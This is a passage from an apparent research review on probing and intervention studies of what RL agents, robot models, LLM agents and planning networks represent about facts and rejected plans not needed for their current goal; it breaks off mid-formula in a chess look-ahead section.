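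With four random walks in the maze, the memory contained more information about the walks than about the maze. This doesn't mean that the network prioritized the walks, because there was more information about them to store. The maze can supply at most 6.7 bits, while recording which of four equally likely ranges each walk was in would take 8 bits in total. It is more useful to compare the same variable at different stages of training, which shows the network becoming more selective.

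Some of the remaining information may come from the network's current input rather than from memory. At this experiment's noise level, the latest reading soon has a weight of about 62% in the best estimate of a random walk, so a network that only passed on its current input would still carry a good deal of information about the walk.

The random walks are noise, like the wall colour in the room. The agents had a single task and no rival option, so the experiment shows that training on reward can filter out noise, but not that an agent drops facts it would need for another task or option.

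### What prediction losses add

In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) tested whether agents had learned facts that their task did not require. The agents explored an L-shaped room containing objects of various shapes and colours. An agent earned a point for each object it visited, and could earn the points again once it had visited every object. Its reward did not depend on the objects' shapes or colours.

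At the end of an episode, a separate decoder received the agent's internal state and a question such as "What shape is the red object?", and gave a one-word answer. Training the decoder did not change the agent. The object might not be in view at the end, so the agent often had to remember it.

One study compared an agent trained only on reward with two that also learned to predict future observations. One had to tell the real future view apart from views taken from other episodes. The other, SimCore, had to generate the future view as an image.

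A decoder that received only the question named the correct shape 4% of the time. Accuracy was also 4% with the reward-only agent and 6% with the agent that picked out views, but 72% with SimCore. For questions about an object's colour, the figures were 10%, 10%, 8% and 81%, in the same order. SimCore also did best on the colour test in a second simulated environment.

The reward-only agent explored well and visited every object more than once, so it had seen what it needed to answer the questions. A more powerful decoder did not help. When the researchers trained an agent to answer questions as well as explore, it was right about shapes 96% of the time, so the network could store the answers. The reward-only agent apparently did not keep this information because its training did not require it.

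The two kinds of prediction probably had different effects because they require different amounts of detail. An agent can often rule out a view from another episode without knowing the shape of every object, but it can't draw the correct view without knowing what will appear in it.

An agent that learns to generate images has a reason to remember both the box and the wall colour while it fetches the key, because either may come back into view. If such an agent tracked the box throughout, researchers could not conclude that an agent trained on reward alone would do so too. Das and colleagues could not test this directly, since their agents only explored and had no goals to switch between.

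### Maps that leave out detours

An agent can also try a route and abandon it. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained recurrent networks to reach given coordinates in simulated houses. The blind agents knew their position and heading relative to the start, but could find a wall only by walking into it. They were rewarded for getting closer to the goal, but not for prediction. In unfamiliar houses, they reached the goal 95% of the time.

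To find out what the agents remembered, the researchers gave one agent's final memory to a second agent, which started from the same place as the first. The second agent took shortcuts through places the first had never visited. It scored 85% for path efficiency, about 13 points higher than when it began with an empty memory or one from an untrained network. The researchers also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the memory. Its drawings overlapped the true plan by 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for drawings from an untrained network's memory.

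The second agent benefited just as much from the memory when it had to travel from the goal back to the start, so the memory was useful for a goal that the first agent had not been pursuing. But the two journeys cover much the same ground, so this doesn't show how much the first agent remembered about parts of the house that mattered only for going somewhere else.

Wijmans and colleagues report that the agents forgot their detours, the parts of a path that roughly formed a loop. The researchers trained another decoder to predict the agent's earlier positions from its memory, and the decoder made systematic errors about detours. In a sample of 216 episodes, 62% contained at least one detour, and the average detour took 101 steps.

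These errors have other possible explanations. A decoder biased toward fairly direct routes would be less accurate about detours even if the agent remembered every part of its path equally well. The decoder also tested only for where the agent had been, and an agent could forget its path into a dead end but still remember that the way was blocked. The second agent's behavior doesn't prove forgetting either, because it would also have skipped the detours if the memory had marked them as useless.

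Detours are closer to the box than random walks are, because the agent once had a reason to pay attention to them. But the agent has already found that the detour doesn't help, while the gate in the room would still let it out. Even if the agent forgot the detour, it might remember an alternative that still worked.

The study also tested an agent with a depth camera, and the results were mixed. The floor plan was slightly harder to decode from the trained agent's memory than from an untrained agent's by the overlap measure (40.1% against 42.9%), but easier by a measure that gave equal weight to open and blocked space (61.8% against 53.1%). An agent that can see has less need to remember details, like the agent with the box in plain view.

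### Agents with different kinds of goal

*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) compared agents that had to find an object, such as a bowl, with agents that had to reach given coordinates. The researchers made all the networks follow the same human-chosen routes, so that differences in route would not cause differences in activations. They trained a set of decision trees to read facts from each network's memory, and used untrained networks as a baseline.

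A probe could decode whether the better of the two object-seeking agents could see its target, whether nearby places were free of obstacles and whether the agent had been somewhere before, all more easily than in the untrained networks. The probe did better for places in front of the agent than behind it. For one spot directly ahead, it scored 0.75, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The agent's distance from its starting point was no easier to decode than in an untrained network.

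In the coordinate-seeking agents, the probe could decode the distance from the start. It could also decode whether nearby places were free, but it could do the same in the untrained networks, so the agents did not have to learn this. Part of this information came from the sensor that gave the agents the distance and direction to their goal.

Dwivedi and colleagues then removed selected units by fixing them at their average values. For the object-seeking agent, removing the ten units most useful for detecting the target reduced path efficiency far more than removing 50 random units. For a coordinate-seeking agent, removing 50 units from which free space could be decoded had almost no effect, so the agent evidently didn't depend on them. Removing six units that carried the distance to the goal drastically reduced its performance.

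The routes were the same, but this study differs from the crossed experiment with the key and the box because the researchers trained a separate network for each kind of goal and gave the networks different inputs. Either the separate training or the different inputs could explain what the networks retained. The researchers also measured each agent's distance from its own target, but did not test whether an agent looking for a bowl kept track of an object it might be asked to find next.

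### Reading the current subgoal from the activations

If a single network can pursue several options, the experimenter first has to know which one is active. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) showed that a network's activations can help to identify it. They trained transformers on recordings of expert agents that visited coloured squares on a seven-by-seven grid in a particular order. Each subgoal was to visit a certain pair of colours in sequence. The transformers learned to predict the expert's next move, and in some cases the next observation, but the data contained no subgoal labels.

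A linear probe could nevertheless identify the current subgoal more often than chance. Its accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the network, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. Some of the remaining error was probably unavoidable, since an expert's first few moves may fit several subgoals. The probe assigned a higher probability to the correct subgoal as the network received more of the expert's moves.

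The researchers also trained a small adjustment to the network's activations for each subgoal. They could make the network complete a course of 12 colours by applying these adjustments in sequence, although the courses in its training data had only six. This shows that the network can pursue a subgoal when something in its activations selects it. The result is weaker evidence that the network normally selects subgoals using the same information the probe reads, because the researchers trained the adjustments to produce the right behaviour.

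Training the networks partly to predict their next observations made the adjustments work better. When the researchers gave this prediction very little weight, some networks failed to learn usable subgoals, though the researchers suspect that this was peculiar to their environment. Predicting observations may therefore help a network represent its current subgoal, as well as facts that it doesn't need.

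In the room, a probe like this could show when the agent had committed to the key, and the experimenter could then test whether its activations also encoded the box's position. Kobayashi and colleagues did not run this second test. Their networks also received the whole grid at every step, so finding the position of another colour in the activations would not have shown that the network was remembering it.

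### Which kinds of variable the experiments tested

The table sorts these results by how the variable relates to what the agent is doing and by what the agent was learning from.

| Study | Training signal | Needed for the current goal | Never needed | Needed only for another option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambrechts and colleagues | Reward | Information rose | Information fell, but some remained | Not tested |
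| Das and colleagues, reward-only agent | Reward | Not tested | Shape and colour no better than guessing from the question | Not tested |
| Das and colleagues, SimCore | Reward and generating future views | Not tested | Shape 72%, colour 81% | Not tested |
| Wijmans and colleagues | Reward | Floor plan partly decodable | Not tested | Only abandoned detours, which were harder to decode |
| Dwivedi and colleagues | Reward | Target and free space decodable | Not tested | Not tested |
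| Kobayashi and colleagues | Next move, sometimes next observation | Current subgoal decodable | Not tested | Not tested |

None of these experiments gave one network two different goals in the same surroundings and probed for the same fact under both. Robots that follow written instructions would suit this test, because an experimenter can ask for a different object without moving anything on the table.

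### Robots given a new instruction in the same scene

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) probed one of them, OpenVLA, as it picked up a bowl and put it on a plate in a simulation. In most layers, linear probes were over 90% accurate at reading relations between objects, such as whether the bowl was on the plate. They were about as accurate at reading which object the robot should move towards next.

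These figures are hard to interpret. The researchers removed facts that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames, but did not otherwise balance the data. For a fact true in 5% of frames, a probe that always predicted "false" would be 95% accurate. They also grouped results by type of relation, so the figures combine objects the robot had to move with objects it could ignore. And since the robot received a new camera image at every step, a probe might succeed just because an object was in view.

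A robot may also make little use of its instruction. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model that learned 24 simulated tasks from images alone and succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model that also received instructions. The training and testing scenes were so similar that the image was usually enough to identify the task. If changing the instruction doesn't change such a robot's activations, the robot may be ignoring its goal rather than tracking everything whatever the goal is.

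Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, varied the goal while keeping the scene fixed. They gave six robot models a scene from training but asked for a different object in it, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Three models went to where the scene's original target had been during training. The other three usually went to where the requested object had been in its own training scenes, even though it was now somewhere else.

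In a related test, the researchers kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the requested object and another one. Five models almost always went to the requested object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. Its attention (how strongly one part of a transformer's input draws on another) linked the object's name to the object's new position in the image. The model had apparently located the object, even though it usually didn't reach for it.

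They then blocked two routes by which the instruction could affect the arm. One passes through the part of the network that processes the image, where the object's name can be matched to a location, and the other goes directly from the instruction to the action. By a stricter count, the unaltered model reached the moved object 29 times in 200. Blocking the image route reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The model was therefore using the object's current location, but a learned link between the instruction and the old location usually overrode it.

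In a test that changes the goal midway, an agent could fail for the same reason. Its activations might encode the box's true position, but it might walk out of habit to where the box often was during training.

Zhang and colleagues measured attention to the object the robot was supposed to fetch but did not probe for the objects it was supposed to leave alone. They also describe a result from Swann and colleagues that comes closer to testing focus. Swann's team took activations at the image positions from a run of π0.5 with one instruction and inserted them into a run with another. This could redirect the arm to the first run's target, so those activations evidently carry the location of whichever object the instruction names.

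A focused representation would depend on the goal in this way, but so would one that recorded every object's position and marked one as the target. Running the crossed experiment with the objects hidden from the cameras would distinguish the two.

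## What probes find in language models acting as agents

A language model that acts as an agent often receives a text description of its surroundings. Experimenters then know which words introduced each fact, so they can probe for it both at those words and at the point where the model chooses its next action. The two probes can give very different results.

### Moving objects between containers

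In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (2024), Li and colleagues ran an early direct test of which state abstractions language models use. In their planning task, REPLACE, a model reads where some objects are and where they should end up, then lists the actions that will get them there. The objects are kept in a row of containers. The agent can move left or right by one container, pick up an object from the container beside it, or put an object down there.

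In one problem, the agent is beside a basket that holds a creature and a letter. The creature should stay there and the agent should end up carrying the letter, so the best next action is to pick it up. Later, the agent must fetch a key from the left and move a beer from one container to another on the right. A crown at the far end is already where it belongs.

Each kind of abstraction requires different facts about this problem. π*-irrelevance requires only the next object to handle and its direction. Q*-irrelevance also requires the agent's location, what the agent is holding and which containers it has yet to visit, because the value of an action depends on how many moves remain. Model-irrelevance requires the location of every object, including the crown. None of the three requires the names of the containers, because the agent moves by direction.

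The researchers trained probes with one hidden layer on the activations from which the model chose its next action. They converted the results to a recovery rate, where 0% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. They compared models given only two worked examples with models they fine-tuned on 10,000 problems. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of Llama 2 13B from 3% to 88% and changed the recovery rates as follows.

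| Fact | Weakest abstraction that needs it | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the containers | None | 21% | 18% |
| Current location of every object | Model-irrelevance | 4% | 8% |
| Objects the agent is holding | Q*-irrelevance | 32% | 29% |
| Agent's location | Q*-irrelevance | 17% | 98% |
| Containers still to visit | Q*-irrelevance | 0% | 59% |
| Next object to handle | π*-irrelevance | 12% | 80% |
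| Next direction | π*-irrelevance | 18% | 92% |

In another model, Mistral 7B, recovery rose by 40 to 50 points for the next direction, the agent's location and the containers still to visit. In both models, recovery changed by less than five points for container names and object locations.

What the probes recover does not fully match what the task requires. An agent can put down only what it is holding, yet the recovery rate for held objects stayed near 30%. The models also kept some information about container names, which the task does not require. Fine-tuning on the task reduced this information without removing it in the largest Phi-3 model in the study, where the recovery rate for the names fell from 40% to 23%.

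REPLACE gives the agent one goal and no alternative way to reach it. The row for object locations combines objects that never have to move, like the crown, with ones the agent will need in a few moves, like the beer. The study therefore tests whether a model encodes what it needs for its next actions, but not whether it stops tracking what matters only for an option it isn't pursuing.

Some of Li and colleagues' original problems mentioned the objects' colours as a distraction. The researchers also made colour relevant in a new version, where the desired arrangement specified colours and the agent could repaint any object beside it a different colour. They trained one copy of Llama 2 13B on each version. Probes could not recover whether a nearby object was *not* a given colour from the copy trained on the original problems, but their recovery rate was 38% with the copy trained on the new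 ones. Recovery of the colour itself rose only from 0% to 2%. The training apparently led the model to encode whether it could paint an object a certain colour, rather than the object's current colour.

This is good evidence that a task's requirements affect what a model learns to encode, but it comes from two separately trained networks rather than one network switching between options.

### Facts stored where the text mentions them

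Despite the low figure for object locations, the model's activations still encoded where most objects were. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes separate activations for each one. When Li and colleagues probed the tokens that named the objects, they recovered 96% of current locations and 95% of desired ones. Adding the activations from which the model chose its action reduced both figures to 93%. Scoring was equally strict for the low figure, since that probe also had to identify all the objects in a container to get credit.

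A transformer doesn't overwrite the activations of earlier tokens. At each later token, its attention heads compare a query with a key from each earlier token and copy information mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. The location of the letter can therefore stay in the activations of the word "letter" until the model needs it. The REPLACE results fit retrieval on demand better than they fit deletion.

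In these models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the text before it. If a prompt describes a room before giving the goal, the activations for the description are identical under every goal. Only activations at tokens after the goal can be selective for what the goal needs. To test whether a goal changes what a language model stores about a room, an experimenter has to state the goal before describing the room.

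High recovery at an object's own token isn't surprising, since the name of its container usually appears a few words earlier. It also doesn't show that the model retrieves the location from that token, and Li and colleagues did not test whether their models used the information the probes found.

Another of their results is harder to interpret for the same reason. After fine-tuning, probes recovered which objects were in the container beside the agent at a rate of 91%. The researchers concluded that the model had combined each object's location with the agent's. But the probes may have compared the two locations themselves, because they received both the object's tokens, which reveal its location, and the activations at the point of choice, which reveal the agent's.

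### Looking up the answer late

Two studies from 2026 provide better evidence about when models combine such facts. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts about seven boxes. Each text listed each box's contents, then described changes, such as someone putting a watch into Box 1 or removing a jar from Box 2. It ended with an unfinished sentence about one box, which the model had to complete with that box's contents.

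The researchers probed CodeLlama-13B at the last token before its answer. One set of probes predicted which box, if any, held each object, and a second set predicted only whether an object was in the box the model was asked about. For objects that the text had mentioned, the first set was right less than 30% of the time, where chance was about 12%. The second set was right nearly 90% of the time, where chance was about 50%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect accuracy, these scores are at most 0.2 and about 0.8. Some of the 0.2 may come from objects in the queried box, which both sets covered.

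Tang and colleagues also could not decode a box's updated contents from the model's activations at the sentence that changed them. The model seems to have gathered the relevant facts only after reading which box the question was about, rather than computing each box's contents as it read.

This comes close to the crossed design, because the same network was asked about different boxes, and its final activations mostly encoded information about the box it had to report on. But a question about Box 1 makes Box 3 irrelevant, so the result doesn't show whether a model would track Box 3 if it might still choose to open it.

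Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used interventions to find out where such answers come from. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock. After an instruction to swap the contents of R and S, the model must answer what is in R. It could update its state representation at the swap to record that R now contains the sock. Or it could leave the original record unchanged and, when asked about R, work out that it should look up S instead and retrieve the sock from the first part of the text.

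The researchers tested four Gemma and Llama models by copying activations from one text into the corresponding place in another. The two texts differed in one detail, such as whether Box S contained a sock or a cup, so the effect on the answer showed which activations carried that detail. Two findings support late lookup. In the later layers, information about the object moved from its original mention to the answer without passing through the boxes mentioned after the swap. Information about the swap also had a stronger effect at the point where the model answered than at the end of the sentence describing the swap.

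In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. One group of these heads seems to pass on the answer's position in the text rather than the identity of the object. When Oh and Demberg replaced the group's attention pattern with one from a text where the answer was in a different position, the model's score for the object in that position rose by 6.79. In a control, the other text had different objects but the answer was in the same position, and the score for that text's answer rose by only 0.26.

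If an agent in the room worked this way, the box's current position might not be in any single token. One sentence would give the box's starting position and another would describe a push, and the model would combine them only when it needed the box. An experimenter could probe every token during the walk to the key and still not find the current position, even though the model could work it out as soon as the goal changed.

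Late lookup can also cause errors. Tang and colleagues found that when the text says someone has removed an object from a box, the models mark the object's name with a kind of "removed" tag. Probes could read the tag at both the object's name and the box's number, but erasing it changed the answer only when done at the object's name. The models therefore tend to treat the object as gone from every box. If a hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3, but CodeLlama-13B left it out in 84% of such cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 49%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the larger one's lower error rate suggests that newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

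### A map that fades after reasoning

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons in writing before it acts. The model moved one square at a time through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, with the whole grid in its prompt. The researchers probed its activations just before and just after the written reasoning.

Before the reasoning, the probe correctly labelled the goal's square 83% to 99% of the time and the agent's square 72% to 100% of the time, depending on the size of the grid. It often gave neighbouring squares the same labels, so the decoded map was blurred. The square it rated most likely to hold the agent or the goal was on average less than two squares from the true position, even in the largest grids. The probe was much worse at identifying walls.

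A focused agent should not have this gap, because it would represent at least the walls that affect its current route. The poor results for walls therefore look more like coarse encoding than focus. But the figures cover all the walls in a grid, so they could hide good recovery of the few that mattered for the next moves. Comparing walls beside the agent's route with walls elsewhere would help distinguish these explanations. The probe's training may also have contributed to the blur, because the researchers repeated examples of agent and goal squares until they were as common as the most frequent kind, which encourages a probe to apply those labels too widely.

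The decoded maps help explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. With only four possible moves, some of them would be right by chance.

The accuracy of the map fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it, while the accuracy of decoding the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Plans of five or more moves became harder to decode after the reasoning.

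This resembles a shift towards π*-irrelevance, since a model that has already chosen to move left no longer needs the map to output "left". However, the goal stayed the same throughout the reasoning, and no option became inactive. The change occurred as the model went from working out a move to making it, so it isn't evidence that the model stopped tracking an alternative.

The map may also have remained available outside the probed tokens. The probes covered only three tokens on each side of the reasoning, and the model could still attend to the tokens describing the grid, which remained in the context. Some spatial information even became slightly easier to read, as the average error in estimating the distance to the goal fell from 3.2 moves to 2.7, though another measure of the same probe's accuracy got slightly worse.

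The single-layer interventions also suggest that the information was in more than one place. None of the 456 attempts changed the chosen action, even when the researchers altered the grid's own tokens. If later tokens can fetch the agent's position from the grid at several layers, an edit to one layer would leave the other copies intact.

### A useless key and two good routes

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether a useless object would affect the model's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always collected the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. Whatever the model represented, irrelevant objects sometimes influenced its actions.

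In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed through a useless key. The model collected the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with reaching it in 76% when the grid contained no key.

This grid offers a real choice between two options, which REPLACE does not. An experimenter could wait until the model had started along one route and then probe for an obstacle on the other, but Arghal and colleagues used the grid only to study behaviour. The test would work better if the other route were out of view. The researchers tried hiding parts of the grid, but GPT-OSS-20B and the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking both retraced their steps unnecessarily and headed for dead ends they had already seen, so the whole grid was kept visible.

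### Alternatives placed in front of a model

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) looked at actions a model could have taken but didn't. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to write complete plans for two kinds of problem, stacking blocks and delivering packages by plane. They then stopped at a random point in each plan, added each possible next action in turn, and recorded the model's activations as it processed that action.

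Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal actions almost perfectly, whatever kind of plans the model had learned from, but the model's output probabilities often didn't separate the two. After training on the shortest plans the researchers could generate, the model gave almost no probability to anything except the action it had chosen. It ranked all the legal actions above all the illegal ones in only 9% of block-stacking plans and 4% of delivery plans, compared with 80% and 82% after training on random sequences of legal actions.

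The probes show that the model trained on efficient plans has information about its alternatives, even though its output probabilities alone might suggest that it has none. But each alternative was already in the model's input when the researchers probed for it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model can assess an alternative in its input, but weak evidence that it represents that alternative while writing its own plan. To test the second claim, the researchers would have to probe the unfinished plan before adding any candidate action.

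A planner needs to know both whether the robot's arm is empty and which block is on which. The state probes decoded the first perfectly and the second less accurately. Emami and colleagues suggest the difference may come from the data, because the arm was empty about half the time, while any particular pair of blocks was rarely stacked together. They did not probe for blocks absent from the problem, so the study doesn't compare relevant facts with irrelevant ones.

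Neither REPLACE nor Emami and colleagues' study shows that random training gives a model a much more complete state representation. In REPLACE, average recovery of the facts needed for model-irrelevance fell from 31% to 27% when Li and colleagues added random legal moves to the training data. This need not conflict with the benefit Emami and colleagues found, because their large improvement was in the output probabilities, and their probes for legal actions were already almost perfect without random training.

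A model could hold accurate information internally and still plan badly. The researchers trained the models on problems with three to five blocks, then tested them on problems with six to ten. On these larger problems, the model trained on ordinary random sequences reached none of the goals, even though probes could still distinguish legal actions from illegal ones.

### Information that a model cannot use for a new task

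A model can also learn the layout of a place from its prompt and then fail to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, assigned an unrelated word to each square of a hidden grid. They then gave models a long list of the words encountered while wandering from square to square. As the list grew, the models' activations came to mirror the grid, with words from neighbouring squares closer together.

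The researchers then gave examples of a simple rule, such as answering with the word two squares below, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. The four open models tested were right at most about 40% of the time on a four-by-four grid. Some were right more than 75% of the time when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so difficulty with the rule explained only part of the errors. The activations for the same words also reflected the grid less accurately in the examples than in the original list. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" in a context where it can be decoded but does not contribute to the model's response.

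GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, reasoning models from 2025, did better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models made almost no mistakes when the prompt stated the coordinates. More recent models may do better.

Another reason an agent might search for the box after its goal changes is that its activations still encode where the box is, but this representation doesn't affect its behavior.

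### When the agent no longer has its history

An agent can retrieve information on demand only while the original text is available. On long tasks, developers often shorten the agent's history to save space, so the agent can't look up what they removed.

Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, looked for the shortest record an agent could use in place of its history. They used GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and had an automated search write a small program for each type of task. After every step, the program updated the record and discarded the original text. In household tasks that involved finding an object and putting it somewhere, the record was 71% shorter than the full history, and the agent succeeded 96% of the time instead of 100%. Across ten types of task, they found no systematic difference in success. The reduction in length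 varied widely, and was only 7% for tasks that involved two objects.

For the simple household tasks, the record contained the agent's location, the places it had searched, the target's location, what the agent was carrying and the phase of the task. When the agent saw the target, the program saved the target's location, changed the phase to "pickup" and emptied a list called "frontier", apparently of places still to search. A focused agent would do something similar when it switched from searching to fetching. But the unsearched places are of no use once the agent has found the target, so they are more like the detours that the blind navigation agents forgot than like a second exit.

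Chittepu and colleagues measured what the agent needs to succeed, which may differ from what its activations encode. But their method can make the agent lose information that a transformer with its full history would still have. Suppose the agent passes a mug while looking for a bar of soap, and the program doesn't record the mug. If the user then asks for the mug instead, the agent will have to find it again.

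## Whether planning networks represent the plans they reject

An agent that compares two plans has to represent both during the comparison, but it may or may not keep the rejected plan afterwards. This matters for focus because the rejected plan is an option the agent isn't pursuing.

A plan is different from a state variable, though. In the room with two exits, the agent could drop its plan to push the box onto the plate but still remember where the box is, then make a new plan if the key failed. Most research on planning networks looks for plans and uses agents that see the whole board at every step, so they don't have to remember where anything is.

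The alternatives can also be either plans or goals. The door and the gate are alternative plans for one goal, getting out, whereas an agent that could fetch either a key or a coin has alternative goals. Most of the evidence concerns alternative plans.

### Sokoban and the DRC network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. In the version researchers usually study, the floor is eight squares by eight, with four boxes and four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

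In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that plays Sokoban well. Its memory is laid out like the board, and each layer contains 32 grids, called channels, with one number per square. The usual version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, with each pass called a tick. The network learns from reward alone, without a built-in transition model or search procedure.

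Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, probed a DRC for two facts about each square: the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe was linear and received only the 32 activations for that square in one layer. The probes did far better than probes trained on the raw observation, and the directions they decoded usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

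These routes grew over the first few ticks, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several growing at once. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plans predicted its later moves more accurately.

The decoded plan sometimes dropped a route it had first included. In one level, the shortest route for a box ran down a corridor, but pushing the box that way would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. The plan included the corridor at first, then switched to a longer route within a few ticks. In other levels, the plan sent two boxes to the same target before redirecting one of them. The researchers designed these levels to make such changes easy to see, so the examples show that the network can represent a route and then drop it, but not how often it does.

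To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations on the short route towards "never", and edited one square at the start of the long route towards the direction that led along it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tried this on 200 levels where the agent had a choice of two routes and 200 where a box did. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using untrained probes.

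| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | With untrained probes | Box takes the long route | With untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network evidently uses the plans that the probes decode. But the success of these edits doesn't show that the long route was already in the activations, because the network may have found it by searching again after the short route was suppressed.

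### Why the decoded plans can hide alternatives

Bush and colleagues labelled each square with what the agent went on to do there. Their probes therefore learned to decode the plan the agent followed, and they could give only one answer per square. Where two routes diverge, such a probe must output one direction, even if the activations encode both equally. Most squares on a rejected route are labelled "never", so a probe may learn to output "never" there even if the activations retain some information about the route. The network can therefore still represent a route that is missing from the decoded plan, and an experimenter would need a probe trained on the routes the agent did not take to find out whether it does.

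Bush and colleagues also changed the walls after the agent had made a plan. When they blocked the planned route, the agent formed a new one. When they removed a wall to open a better route, the agent switched to it in some levels but not in others. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. To interrupt a plan at the right time, an agent must keep comparing it with the alternatives, and an agent that did so should have detected the better route more reliably.

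### How one path suppresses another

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another DRC. The researchers could read the plan from single channels without a probe. In a "box down" channel, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box down from there. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 represent paths in this way. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

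The network builds paths with kernels, small grids of weights that calculate a square's new value from the values around it. Some kernels extend a path by one square in the same direction, and others turn a corner. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along any path that runs into them, weakening it and allowing another to take its place. When the negative values were made positive, the neighbouring part of the path stayed active in 85.1% of cases for channels that represent distant moves, and in 48.9% for channels that represent the next few moves.

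Paths can also compete when neither is blocked. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both paths were visible at first, but over the next two steps the slightly stronger one replaced the other, because the channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both paths remained active. So the network can hold two plans at once, but its connections normally eliminate one of them.

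A simplified version shows what this competition erases. Let *d* and *r* be the strengths of "down" and "right" on the box's square. At each tick, they change to

d + (d − r) and r + (r − d),

with any value below 0 set to 0 and any value above 1 set to 1. If they start at 0.52 and 0.50, they become 0.54 and 0.48, then 0.60 and 0.42, then 0.78 and 0.24, and finally 1 and 0. If "right" had started at 0.30, they would also have ended at 1 and 0. No probe could tell from the final values whether the losing path had been nearly as strong or much weaker.

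The real network doesn't seem to store the length of each path either. In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network picked the longer one. It normally picks short paths only because they take fewer ticks to connect. An agent in the room that chose its exit this way might have no record that the gate would take twelve moves, and so nothing to compare with the door if the box later slid closer to the plate.

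The network loses the path, though the facts it would need to rebuild that path remain in view. The experiment is good evidence that a network can stop representing a rejected plan, but it doesn't show whether the network would also stop tracking a box that was out of sight.

### Boxes that wait their turn

While the agent pushes one box, it usually has others still to move. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network keeps plans for these later pushes in separate long-term channels, which are most useful for predicting moves more than ten steps ahead. Paths compete in the short-term channels, so the competition doesn't erase the plans for later pushes.

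When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network holds the second push in a long-term channel until the agent has made the first. The second push then becomes active in a short-term channel.

All four boxes have to reach a target, so the agent will need the later pushes, and representing them is different from tracking an inactive option. In this respect, the pushes are more like the passenger's destination in Dietterich's taxi task than the box in the room. The Sokoban evidence suggests that a network can keep representing the later steps of its plan while suppressing an alternative to the current step.

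We should be careful about applying this to the room, because the inhibition that Taufeeque and colleagues describe acts between directions on the same square, and the plans for the door and the gate would mostly use different squares. Those plans might compete less directly than two routes for one box. The researchers also can't yet explain how the network switches between boxes, which it sometimes does partway through pushing one.

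### Two lines of play in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Researchers have studied the network without the search, so it chooses each move in a single pass through 15 layers. The network is a transformer with one token for each of the 64 squares. Its activations don't carry over from one move to the next, so a rejected plan can persist only from one layer to the next within a pass.

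Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether the network considers its own next move but one. They call this the third move, since the opponent moves in between. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker network does not. In each puzzle, they replaced the activations on one square with activations from a slightly altered board, and measured the change in the log odds of the correct first move,

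log(p / (1 − p)),

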